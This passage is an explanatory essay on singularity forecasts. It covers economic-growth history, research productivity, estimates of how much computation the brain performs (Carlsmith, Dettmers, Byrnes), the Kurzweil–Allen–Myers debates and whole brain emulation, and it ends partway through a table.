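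After about 1960, population growth stopped rising with technology. As people grew richer and better educated, they had fewer children, and technological progress raised incomes instead of population. Kremer allowed for this by assuming that rising income increases population growth up to a certain income level and reduces it beyond that. The world's growth rate peaked at a little over 2 percent in the 1960s and is now below 1 percent, while the formula required almost 6 percent by 2010. Total population had been slightly above the formula's curve, so it did not fall below the curve until the mid-1990s, and anyone who checked only the total would have missed the formula's failure for about thirty years.

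Li and colleagues observe that the hypothesis of hyperbolic growth has returned, now applied to software. If AI systems can do research, companies can spend the proceeds of better technology on running more of them, and the loop Kremer described could restart without any change in birth rates.

The economist Robin Hanson sees the same history as a few long periods of steady exponential growth with abrupt changes between them. In his account, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, about every 900 years after they began farming, and about every 15 years after the Industrial Revolution. The change to farming sped up growth roughly 280-fold, and the change to industry 60-fold. If another change on this scale followed, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson suggested that machine intelligence could cause such a change.

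Two earlier changes are weak evidence for the size of a third, and they do not show that one is due. Hanson's account fits the recent data better than a single accelerating curve does, because it predicts no acceleration within a period. World output has lately grown by about 3 percent a year, a rate that doubles it in about 23 years.

### Evidence that progress has slowed

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist who worked for the US Navy, argued in 2005 that innovation was already declining. He took several thousand important innovations from a reference book on the history of science and technology and divided the number in each decade by the world's population. The rate peaked in 1873. He did the same with patents granted to Americans and found a peak in 1915. He expected the worldwide rate to fall to its medieval level by about 2024.

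Huebner's method makes a decline easy to find. The world's population grew almost fivefold between 1873 and 2005, so innovations per person could fall by nearly four-fifths without any fall in the total. People compiling a reference book also cannot yet know which recent inventions will prove important. Patents per person have since recovered: Americans received about 167,000 patents in 2019, or roughly 0.5 for every thousand people, compared with about 0.4 in 1915. Part of that rise may reflect easier rules and more eager lawyers, which is a reason to distrust patent counts whether they rise or fall.

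Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, measured the output that Americans produce in an hour of work.

| Period | Growth in US output per hour, per year | Years to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1891–1972 | 2.4% | 29 |
| 1972–1996 | 1.4% | 50 |
| 1996–2004 | 2.5% | 28 |
| 2004–2012 | 1.3% | 54 |

Gordon's explanation is that some inventions can happen only once. Electricity, running water and the combustion engine transformed daily life within about a century, and their effects had mostly run their course by 1970. Computers and the internet then brought eight good years. Quiggin, an Australian economist, made a similar point in a review of Kurzweil's book, reprinted in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026). He wrote that people who spend their lives on computers see very rapid progress, while progress outside that sector has "slowed to a crawl". The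 average American spent more time in the car on ordinary errands than a generation earlier.

Recent figures show no clear break with this pattern. *Rast produktivnosti zaradi UI ne bo dosegla ravni računalniške revolucije*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, reports that US productivity grew at a yearly rate of 1.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a measure that removes the effect of working people and machines harder, and it showed a gain of only 0.2 percent over a year earlier. US output per hour has risen by somewhat more than half since 2000. If the country had made a century of progress in that time, at the good period's rate of 2.5 percent a year, output per hour would have grown about twelvefold.

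Kurzweil's defenders can reply that the statistics miss much of what technology does. The economist Michael Spence, interviewed in *Now you see it, now you don't* (Khanna, 2026), thinks the largest economic transformation in history may barely show up in the data. Useful free services such as online maps, for example, add little to measured output. But the statistics also missed much of the value of antibiotics and electric light, so mismeasurement can explain the slowdown only if it has grown worse since 1970.

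Productivity gains may also lag behind new technology. In *Is the AI job apocalypse finally here?*, Quiggin (2026) recalls economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The gains arrived in the 1990s but soon faded. Quiggin sees a similar pattern four years after ChatGPT, with great excitement but little growth.

### More and more research for the same progress

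*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), a study of slowing progress by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, measures how much research it takes to keep a technology improving. It divides the technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. The paper calculates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so that the figure reflects spending on laboratories as well as people.

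Computer chips are their best-known example. From 1971 to 2014 the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35 percent a year, in line with Moore's law, while the research effort behind it increased 18-fold. Each researcher therefore contributed an eighteenth as much to the growth rate in 2014 as in 1971. If research effort had stayed at its 1971 level and the growth rate were proportional to it, chip density would have been growing by only about 2 percent a year by 2014, doubling every 35 years instead of every two.

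Bloom and his colleagues found the same pattern in crop yields and medicine. In the US economy as a whole, research effort has increased 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth has slowed. They concluded that the country must double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

The measure counts percentages because the law of accelerating returns is also a claim about percentages, namely that the growth rate stays constant or rises. Critics can object that this overlooks absolute gains. A chip researcher in 2014 did add far more transistors than one in 1971, because each percentage point of growth stood for millions of them.

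These results are compatible with the smooth curves that Kurzweil plotted, and he also said that more money flows into a technology as it succeeds. But they contradict the idea that progress speeds up because earlier progress makes the next step easier. For chips, the next step became harder, and the curve stayed smooth because companies kept hiring more researchers. They cannot do that forever with people, because a country that doubles its researchers every 13 years would have about 200 times as many after a century. AI systems that do research could remove this limit if research on AI does not itself become harder too quickly.

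### Would ever cheaper computing speed up the whole economy?

Even if computing keeps improving exponentially, the rest of the economy may not follow. The Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus examined this in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015). He defined an economic singularity as a sharp and continuing acceleration of growth caused by computers and AI, a narrower idea than the technological singularity. He then worked out which signs of it should appear in the statistics before it happened.

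If consumers cause the acceleration, they should spend a growing share of their money on the products whose prices fall fastest. If producers cause it, by replacing workers with machines, then the owners of machines and software should receive a growing share of income, the stock of capital should grow faster than output, and productivity and wages should accelerate. *Economics Nobel Prize winner sees no singularity on the horizon* (C C, 2018) gives the simplest version of this reasoning, arguing that automation should raise productivity well before a singularity, but that productivity had been weak for a long time.

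Most of Nordhaus's tests came out negative. Products with fast-falling prices did not generally gain a larger share of spending, and neither productivity nor the ratio of capital to output was accelerating. However, capital's share of income had risen and information technology had become a larger part of all capital, both as predicted. When he extended those two trends, the singularity was still on the order of a century away. His data show that several decades of rapidly improving computers had not started the process, but the data end before modern AI, so they cannot show what it will do.

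Quiggin reduces the issue to one number, the elasticity of demand for computation, which measures how much more people buy when the price falls. Suppose computing takes 5 percent of all spending and its price halves. With an elasticity of 0.5, people buy 1.4 times as much and spend 29 percent less on it. With an elasticity of 1.5, they buy 2.8 times as much and spend 41 percent more. After ten halvings, which make computing about a thousand times cheaper, its share of spending in the first case is below 0.2 percent, and even rapid further improvement hardly affects total growth. In the second case, computing would account for all spending within nine halvings, and total growth would approach the growth rate of computing.

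Only an elasticity very close to one keeps the share steady, which economists call a knife-edge. Quiggin first published this argument in *Singularity draft review* (2005, as John Q), where he guessed that the elasticity was slightly above one. He also gave a reason why it might stay close to one. In weather forecasting, each equal improvement requires multiplying the computing power, so exponentially cheaper computers improve forecasts only at a steady pace. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), Quiggin notes that information technology's share of the economy has stayed roughly constant for decades. He now finds it slightly more plausible that AI will transform fields such as programming and mathematics and leave many others unchanged, though he thinks nobody can be sure.

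Forecasts of economic growth for the coming decade differ widely. According to *AI's phony war?*, a newsletter article, the US central bank and the Congressional Budget Office both expect growth below 2 percent a year, and the economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI could add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested annual growth of 10 to 15 percent. The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider anything above 10 percent extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years and think 4 to 5 percent more reasonable. They also believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, so they expect something like an intelligence explosion without explosive economic growth.

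*AI anxiety*, from the same newsletter, explains how that could happen. As automated services become cheap, people spend more of their income on things that still need human time, such as health care and education, so overall growth comes to depend on these slow-growing sectors. If AI made half of all work free and everybody who did it moved to the other half, those sectors would produce about twice as much. After that one gain, the economy would grow only as fast as they do. This limit lasts only as long as some necessary work still needs people.

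## How much computation does the human brain perform?

Moravec based his dates on an estimate that the brain performs 10¹⁴ operations per second, and Kurzweil based his on 10¹⁶. Other published estimates range from about 10¹² to well over 10²¹. Carlsmith (2020) compared four methods of estimating this number in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. He is a philosopher, not a neuroscientist, but he consulted more than 30 experts for the report.

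One method is to count the signals that brain cells send one another and estimate how much arithmetic it takes to imitate them. Another is to take a part of the brain whose work computers can already do and scale up the computation they use to the whole brain. The remaining two use the brain's energy supply and the rate at which it moves information.

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do any intellectual task the brain can do, with the right software. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10 percent. The chance that the requirement lies between these two figures, which differ by a factor of a million, could therefore be almost one half.

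### Enough computation and the least possible

The brain does not do floating-point arithmetic, so its speed can't be measured in FLOP/s as a computer chip's can. Carlsmith therefore asks how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do the brain's work. He compares this to planning a brick bridge when the only known bridge is an old one across the same river. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need only half as many. If it is made of steel, no number of bricks is equivalent to it, but an engineer can still work out how many bricks would carry the same load.

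The brain is the only known example of a system with human intelligence. Studying it can show that some amount of computation is enough, but not that a machine would need as much. It is much harder to show that a machine needs at least a certain amount, because that requires ruling out every method that uses less, including methods nobody has thought of.

### Counting the signals between neurons

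Carlsmith relied most on counting the signals between neurons, of which the brain has about 10¹¹. When a neuron fires, it sends a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, along a fibre to its synapses, the junctions where it meets other neurons. There the spike releases chemicals that make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire.

The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, and an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. In the simplest model, each arriving spike adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one addition, or one FLOP. Carlsmith's upper allowance is 100 FLOP. It covers the 40 FLOP that the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar budgeted for the way a spike's effect rises and fades, and leaves a margin for other complications. The two ends of the range are then:

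- Low: 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 10¹³ FLOP/s
- High: 10¹⁵ synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOP = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Many earlier authors assumed much faster firing, often around 100 spikes per second, which would take more energy than the brain has available. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second in each neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and that 13 would use more than the whole body. Kurzweil's figure of 10¹⁹ for copying a particular person is based on 100 signals per second on each connection. At one signal per second, the same calculation gives 10¹⁷.

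The estimate also assumes that a computer can skip a synapse until a spike arrives. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse a thousand times a second. Even at one FLOP per update, that takes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks a computer can skip idle synapses, since nothing relevant happens there between spikes. Much of today's hardware wastes computation multiplying by zero, but he regards that as an engineering problem.

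Learning could add to the computation, because experience changes the strength of synapses. Carlsmith's best guess is that learning requires no more computation than signalling, partly because many of the changes are slow, but he counts this among his largest uncertainties. He expects the brain's other ways of signalling to add little. Hormone-like chemicals, for instance, spread slowly and act on whole groups of cells. Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, are about as numerous as neurons, but according to one estimate each uses only about 3 percent as much energy as a neuron.

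### How complicated is a single neuron?

A neuron also combines its inputs to determine whether it fires. The units in artificial neural networks do this by adding up their inputs and applying a simple threshold. Eugene Izhikevich's model reproduces many firing patterns of real neurons with two equations. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations describe how charged particles flowing through the cell's membrane produce a spike.

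All three can treat the neuron as a single point. Real neurons receive most of their inputs on dendrites, branching extensions of the cell that can produce spikes of their own. In one set of recordings from living animals, the dendrites produced five to ten times as many spikes as the cell body.

In 2020, David Beniaguev and colleagues fed random inputs to a detailed simulation of a neuron from the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and trained artificial neural networks to predict its output to the millisecond. They needed a network seven layers deep. When they removed the currents through one type of receptor, called NMDA, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. Carlsmith calculated that the deep network does about ten million multiplications and as many additions to predict each millisecond of output, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

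| Model of how one neuron fires | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold unit, updated every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's two equations | 13,000 | About 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley equations | 1.2 million | About 10¹⁷ |
| Seven-layer network | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10²¹ |

The last row is the best evidence for a very high figure, but it is an upper bound. Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller network might work. In 2023, Aaron Spieler and colleagues matched the same simulated neuron using a model with only about ten thousand adjustable numbers. If the model uses each number about once per millisecond, it needs around 2 × 10⁷ FLOP/s, or 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for the whole brain. That is a thousand times less than the seven-layer network needs, but still above Carlsmith's range.

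Predicting a system's behaviour may also take far more computation than the system can usefully perform. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which can't be used as a supercomputer even though predicting it requires one. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a direct test in which researchers try to teach a real neuron a task that such a network can learn, such as recognizing handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that single neurons do a great deal of computation. The computer scientist Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy on the report, was very sceptical that one neuron could do such a task.

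Simpler models have also done well. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues predicted the average firing rate of a detailed model neuron in response to many different inputs. A two-layer network explained 94 percent of the variation, compared with 82 percent for a single layer. Average firing rates are easier to predict than individual spikes, so how complicated a neuron seems depends partly on whether the exact timing of its spikes matters, which neuroscientists still disagree about. Carlsmith guesses that rates are enough in many parts of the brain but not everywhere. Some neurons in the owl's hearing system, for example, respond to time differences of less than ten microseconds.

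### Scaling up from the eye and the visual cortex

Moravec's retina calculation is the best-known example of estimating the brain's computation by scaling up from one part. In his summary *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) objects that the retina does more than the edge and motion detection Moravec assumed. It also anticipates where moving objects will be, adapts to different light levels, and signals when something expected fails to appear.

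Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the retina's output to the brain. Applied to the whole retina, these would need roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's 10⁹. The brain is between a thousand and a million times as large as the retina, depending on whether one measures size by mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Multiplying by these ratios gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the brain from Moravec's figure and 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ from the networks.

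Carlsmith treats the higher range as weak evidence that his signal count is too low. Nobody has shown that the retina's function requires networks of this size, and the retina is more specialized than most of the brain and less able to change.

Comparing the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes, with an image-recognition network gives a lower estimate. A network called EfficientNet-B2 needs about 10⁹ FLOP to classify one picture. People can recognize about ten pictures a second, which would take the network 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The visual cortex contains about 1 to 10 percent of the brain's neurons, so scaling up by the number of neurons gives 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s for the whole brain.

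That is surely too low, because sorting pictures into a thousand categories is a small part of seeing. Dettmers pointed out that he could see how old the plants outside his window were and how much water and sunshine they needed, even when he did not know their names. If classifying pictures were a thousandth of what the visual cortex does, the estimate would rise to 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. Nobody has measured that fraction, so this estimate only weakly supports Carlsmith's range.

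### Limits from energy and communication

The energy method sets a ceiling. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information, a single 0 or 1, must release a minimum amount of heat. This minimum, Landauer's limit, is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, it comes to

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

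The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most 20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹), or about 7 × 10²¹, bits per second. Carlsmith cites a 2016 calculation by Anders Sandberg that gave 1.6 × 10²² bits per second. Sandberg used 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, less than half of the 3 × 10⁻²¹ that the formula gives.

The number of bits erased differs from the number of FLOP performed, because one operation can erase several bits. When an ordinary computer adds two eight-bit numbers and keeps only an eight-bit sum, for example, it erases about eight bits. At that rate, the brain uses enough energy for at most 9 × 10²⁰ additions per second.

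The argument has gaps. Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a system that erased almost nothing could in principle compute more for the same energy. A computer might also need many operations to imitate a physical process that erases only a few bits. Carlsmith does not think the method is conclusive, but he considers it unlikely that matching the brain takes more computation than this upper bound.

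The brain probably processes far fewer bits per second than thermodynamics allows. Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that nerve cells and synapses use between 10⁵ and 10⁸ times the thermodynamic minimum energy per bit. If that held for the whole brain, it would process about 7 × 10¹³ to 7 × 10¹⁶ bits per second, close to Carlsmith's range from counting signals. But other parts of living cells are much more efficient. The machinery that builds proteins comes within about a factor of ten of the thermodynamic limit.

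The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. Computer scientists rate supercomputers by how many links they can follow per second through a large network. AI Impacts counted each spike crossing a synapse as one link followed, and estimated that the brain follows between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ links per second. The few computers it examined performed about 600 FLOP/s for each link they could follow per second. A computer that matched the brain's communication would therefore typically perform between 10¹⁶ and a few times 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. But engineers chose that ratio for their own purposes, and nothing suggests that the brain needs the same one. Carlsmith mentions the result but did not check it.

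### Dettmers's case for at least 10²¹

Dettmers argued in 2015 that the usual estimates relied on outdated neuroscience, because they treated dendrites as passive cables. Experiments published in 2013 had shown that dendritic spikes help to process what an animal sees. He concluded that a single neuron resembles a small convolutional network, a type of artificial neural network that slides filters over its input to detect patterns. His estimate multiplies four quantities:

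8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5) ≈ 10²¹ FLOP/s.

The first is the number of neurons, and the second is how often each fires per second. The third is the number of synapses on an average neuron, multiplied by five time steps because the effect of an input lingers. The last represents the dendrites as a filter, with five branches on each of 50 dendrites, again over five time steps. He chose five steps because people need about 80 to 200 milliseconds to recognize an object, or two to six frames of ordinary video.

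Dettmers considered this a lower bound. It leaves out learning, the roughly ten billion proteins in each cell (some of which adjust the strength of synapses), and the genes that neurons switch on and off as their tasks change.

Dettmers then asked when computers would reach 10²¹ FLOP/s. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached only 0.58 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on a test that, like most real applications, moves a lot of data around. Its speed would have to double 21 times. That would take until 2037 if speed doubled about every year, until 2053 if it doubled every 1.8 years, and until 2078 if it doubled every three years, the pace at which network connections were improving. Because training AI requires moving even more data than the test does, Dettmers thought the true date might fall after 2100, and he concluded that a singularity this century was unlikely. His 2025 argument relies on the limits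 of chips instead.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain's algorithms might work, replied in 2021 that Dettmers's multiplication counts interactions that do not happen, because it treats every synapse as interacting separately with every branch of the neuron. Each synapse sits on one branch and affects the rest of the neuron only through that branch's overall activity. A simulation could process 10,000 synapses and then 250 branches, which takes 10,250 steps instead of 2.5 million.

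Byrnes also objected that Dettmers's formula combines each of five past moments at a synapse with each of five at a branch, although a program could keep track of the neuron's current state and update it. Most synapses are also idle at any moment, which reduces the computation by roughly another factor of ten. Together these corrections lower the estimate about 50,000-fold, to around 2 × 10¹⁶. Byrnes asked readers not to treat that as his own estimate, since he was only checking Dettmers's arithmetic. In December 2025 he wrote that he was more confident in this criticism than ever.

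Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, made a similar argument based on the shape of dendrites. Carlsmith illustrates it with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs. Adding the inputs and applying one threshold takes about 1,010 FLOP, 1,000 for the additions and about 10 for the threshold. If ten branches each add 100 inputs and apply their own threshold before the cell body combines the results, the total is about 1,120 FLOP, only 11 percent more. Both totals are for updating the whole neuron once. If the branches need updating every millisecond but most synapses are idle, hundreds of branches could still raise an estimate based on spikes by a factor of a hundred or more.

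Byrnes responds to the argument about proteins and genes that simulating a mechanism is different from matching what it does. A metal and plastic heart valve can replace a living one without copying its cells. Carlsmith gives the example of Nvidia's V100 chip, which has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Someone who did not understand the chip and counted one operation per transistor per tick would estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, 200,000 times less than that estimate.

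Dettmers thought it arrogant to expect better algorithms than evolution has found, because a brain that uses so much energy must be under strong pressure to be efficient. But evolution was limited to slow, unreliable cells and could never redesign the brain from scratch. The activity of several thousand neighbouring neurons often follows only about ten independent patterns, which suggests that much of the brain's hardware is redundant. Dettmers also thought the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, does almost all of the computing. But a few people are born without one, and reports describe some of them as having only mildly affected intelligence, though others have severe difficulties.

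Byrnes's arithmetic is convincing, and it removes the reason for treating 10²¹ as a minimum. But a much smaller figure may not be enough, because nobody yet knows which details of a neuron matter.

### The brain compared with today's machines

When Carlsmith wrote, a V100 cost about $10,000, so ten would have supplied 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for about $100,000. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about a billion dollars, performed 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, more than the upper end of his estimate from counting signals. One Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in the less precise arithmetic that AI programs use. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has a peak speed of 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

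The table assumes, as before, that a $1,000 graphics card performs 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2026 and that the speed $1,000 buys keeps doubling every 16 months.

| Estimate for the brain | FLOP/s | Cost in graphics cards, 2026 | When $1,000 would buy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the signal count | 10¹³ | $100 | Already |
| More likely than not enough, for Carlsmith | 10¹⁵ | $10,000 | About 2030 |
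| High end of the signal count | 10¹⁷ | $1 million | About 2039 |
| Dettmers's minimum | 10²¹ | $10 billion | About 2057 |

If price were the only obstacle, the hardware would be less than a century away even by Dettmers's figure. But power would also be a serious obstacle. Ten million graphics cards at a few hundred watts each would draw several gigawatts, the output of several large power stations, while the brain uses 20 watts. Dettmers would add that so many cards could not exchange data fast enough to reach their combined peak speed.

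FLOP/s also don't measure memory. Storing one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses takes 100 terabytes. A V100 holds at most 32 gigabytes, so the ten chips that supply 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could store less than 1 percent of that data, and storing all of it would take more than 3,000 chips. Processors also sit idle if they can't fetch data fast enough. When Izhikevich simulated a network the size of the brain, he did not have the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store its connections, so his program regenerated them at every time step. An intelligent program may not need to store a number for every synapse, but anyone who counts only operations in a forecast is assuming that memory will not be the limit.

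The estimates also exclude the computation needed for training. ResNet-152, another image-recognition network, needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture. Training it took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, a billion times as much.

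## Does the brain have to be scanned or understood first?

Kurzweil expected engineers to get the software for human-level AI by studying the brain. Critics replied that neuroscientists understand the brain far too poorly for this to work by 2045. Others hope to skip most of the understanding through whole brain emulation, which means scanning a particular brain and building a computer model detailed enough to behave as that brain does. The date of the singularity therefore depends on progress in neuroscience, unless developers can produce intelligent software some other way.

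### Allen and Greaves's complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves published an essay called "The Singularity Isn't Near" in MIT Technology Review. They accepted that a singularity might happen one day but denied that it would come by about 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out their argument roughly as follows:

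1. Human-level AI needs intelligent software as well as fast hardware.
2. People could get that software by understanding the brain in scientific detail, by duplicating a brain, or by building something equivalent from scratch.
3. Understanding the brain by 2045 would require neuroscience to speed up enormously, and it shows no sign of doing so.
4. Duplicating a brain requires knowledge of how its parts behave as well as good scans, and that knowledge is not growing exponentially either.
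5. AI research is far from building an equivalent from scratch and is unlikely to improve fast.

Human-level AI will therefore not arrive by 2045, and neither will a singularity that depends on it.

The essay is stricter than this outline and states that the software requires "a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition". If so, nobody can build an equivalent from scratch without first doing most of the work in step 3.

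Allen and Greaves expected slow progress because of what they called the complexity brake. The deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. According to extracts in *Existential risk from AI*, a set of reading notes, they also thought neuroscience breakthroughs come irregularly and sometimes force researchers to rethink what they had considered settled.

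To see how strong such a brake could be, suppose each new level of understanding takes twice as much research as the last, and the amount of research done per decade also doubles every decade. Neuroscientists would then advance at a constant pace of one level per decade, even though their effort grows exponentially. Bloom and his colleagues measured something similar in computer chips, where a growing number of researchers only kept the growth rate steady.

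Allen and Greaves did not have the numbers that the argument needs. AI Impacts points out that slow progress and a long way to go do not by themselves show that the goal lies beyond 2045, and that equally expert people disagreed with Allen and Greaves. Kurzweil lacked numbers too. In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, the biologist Myers (2010) complained that Kurzweil never gave a starting value for his exponential, so nobody could tell how much of the brain scientists understood or how much they still had to learn.

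Kurzweil replied to Allen in the same magazine, and *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post, reprints long extracts from the reply. Allen and Greaves had objected that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law and will hold only until it fails. Kurzweil compared it to thermodynamics, in which a gas behaves predictably as a whole even though each molecule moves unpredictably. He argued that overall progress likewise follows a smooth path, even though nobody can predict a single research project.

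The comparison between a science and a gas is weak because a gas contains an enormous number of molecules obeying the same known laws, while a science may depend on a few discoveries unlike any earlier ones. The smooth curves Kurzweil had in mind also measure the price and capacity of technology, not how well anyone understands the brain.

### How much does the genome say about the brain?

Kurzweil also replied that the brain is simpler than it looks. He said Allen had claimed that every structure and circuit in the brain is unique. Kurzweil thought this was impossible because the brain's design has to fit into the genome.

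Kurzweil had given the arithmetic a year earlier, and Myers quotes it in an essay that Gizmodo republished. The human genome has three billion base pairs of two bits each, which makes six billion bits, or about 800 million bytes. Much of this is repetition, so Kurzweil thought it would compress to about 50 million bytes, of which about half concerns the brain. He equated the remaining 25 million bytes with a million lines of code. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he put the useful information in the whole genome at only 23 million bytes.

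Listing all the brain's connections would take far more than Kurzweil's 25 million bytes. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so listing the target of each of 10¹⁴ connections takes about 460 trillion bytes, some 18 million times as much. Kurzweil explained the gap by saying that the brain repeats the same structures many times. The cerebellum repeats a module of four types of neurons about ten billion times, and the cortex repeats a more complicated pattern-recognizing module about a billion times. Experience adds a great deal of information after birth, but he noted that AI systems can learn from experience too.

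Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, answered that the genome contains instructions for making proteins and rules for when a cell should make them, not the brain's design. The brain takes shape as billions of cells grow, move and signal to one another, and what each cell does depends on its neighbours and its history. Myers called the genome the data and development the program. He gave the example of RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that he reckoned Kurzweil would compress into about 12 bytes. You could not tell from those bytes that RHEB switches one group of proteins on and another off, which biologists had to find out by experiment.

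Kurzweil responded that he had never proposed to build a brain from the genome and was only arguing about how complicated the brain's design could be. He also said he had allowed two decades for reverse-engineering the brain, not one, as news reports had said. Myers then rejected the argument about complexity as well. He wrote that counting the transistors in a processor does not show how little information it takes to write an operating system or a computer game. He accepted that the cortex repeats similar elements, but said each of its main neurons has its own shape and connections, which the genome does not specify. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), a SkepticBlog post, agrees with Kurzweil that computer modelling will eventually succeed, but says that a developing brain gains information from its surroundings that the genome lacks.

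Both men have a point, because they were discussing different quantities. The genome limits how much information evolution could pass on about building a brain that learns. A short recipe that relies on chemistry and experience can produce a vast structure, so the structure's size does not prove that the recipe is long. But a short recipe can still be hard to find. A file of 25 million bytes, or 200 million bits, has 2^200,000,000 possible contents, which is far too many to search blindly. Kurzweil's argument gives some reason to think that a compact design for a learning machine exists, but no reason to expect one by a particular year.

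### Copying a brain without a theory of it

Allen and Greaves assumed that people must understand cognition before they can reproduce it. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, objected that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) had already made the fullest case for this in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap they wrote after an Oxford workshop with experts in neuroscience, scanning and computing.

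"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" distinguishes an emulation from an ordinary simulation, which reproduces some of a system's outward results. An emulation also reproduces their internal causes. To emulate a brain, engineers would need a database of its parts and connections, and rules for how each part changes from moment to moment. They would not need to know why a piece of cortex is organized the way it is.

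The work has three stages. Technicians first preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices and image each slice. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across, so the workshop settled on a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. Software then traces every fibre from slice to slice, finds the synapses, identifies cell types and estimates the strength of each connection. Finally, a computer runs the model inside a simulated body and environment. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a convincing environment would take several hundred trillion FLOP/s, a tiny fraction of what the brain model would need.

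Scanning the inside of the brain matters because behaviour alone reveals too little. Alan Turing, another founder of computing, made this point in 1950 with a small program he wrote for a computer in Manchester. It answered one 16-digit number with another, and he defied anyone to work out its rule from the answers. He doubted that even a thousand years of observation would be enough to work out the rules of machines in general.

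Allen and Greaves also thought a scan would reveal too little. In a comparison discussed in Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they argued that someone with a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy still could not simulate its flight without knowing how the parts work together. Sandberg and Bostrom partly agreed. They wrote that emulation requires some understanding of function, since researchers have to know which data matter and whether the model is behaving correctly. But they thought researchers would need only a broad knowledge of how neurons and synapses respond to signals, which is much less than a theory of intelligence.

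The plan also depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom called scale separation, which means that small-scale events affect large-scale ones only through their averages. This is true of a laser, so physicists can predict how its light builds up without following each atom. It isn't true of turbulent water, where small eddies keep changing the large ones. If the brain has scale separation at some level, an emulation can ignore everything smaller. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

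### How the level of detail changes the date

Nobody knows how much detail would be needed, so Sandberg and Bostrom listed 11 levels and estimated the computing power for most of them. At level 5, for example, they divided the brain's neurons into 10¹⁵ small compartments. Each compartment is updated 10⁴ times a second, and each update takes 10³ FLOP, for a total of 10²² FLOP/s. They then estimated when a million dollars would buy that much computing power. Their earlier date comes from extending the trend in supercomputers, and their later date from extending the slower trend in ordinary computers. The last column instead starts from today's graphics-card prices and assumes that computing power per dollar doubles every 16 months.

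| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Sandberg and Bostrom's dates for $1 million | From 2026 graphics-card prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 or 2023 | Already |
| 4 | Single spikes and the state of each synapse | 10¹⁸ | 2019 or 2042 | About 2030 |
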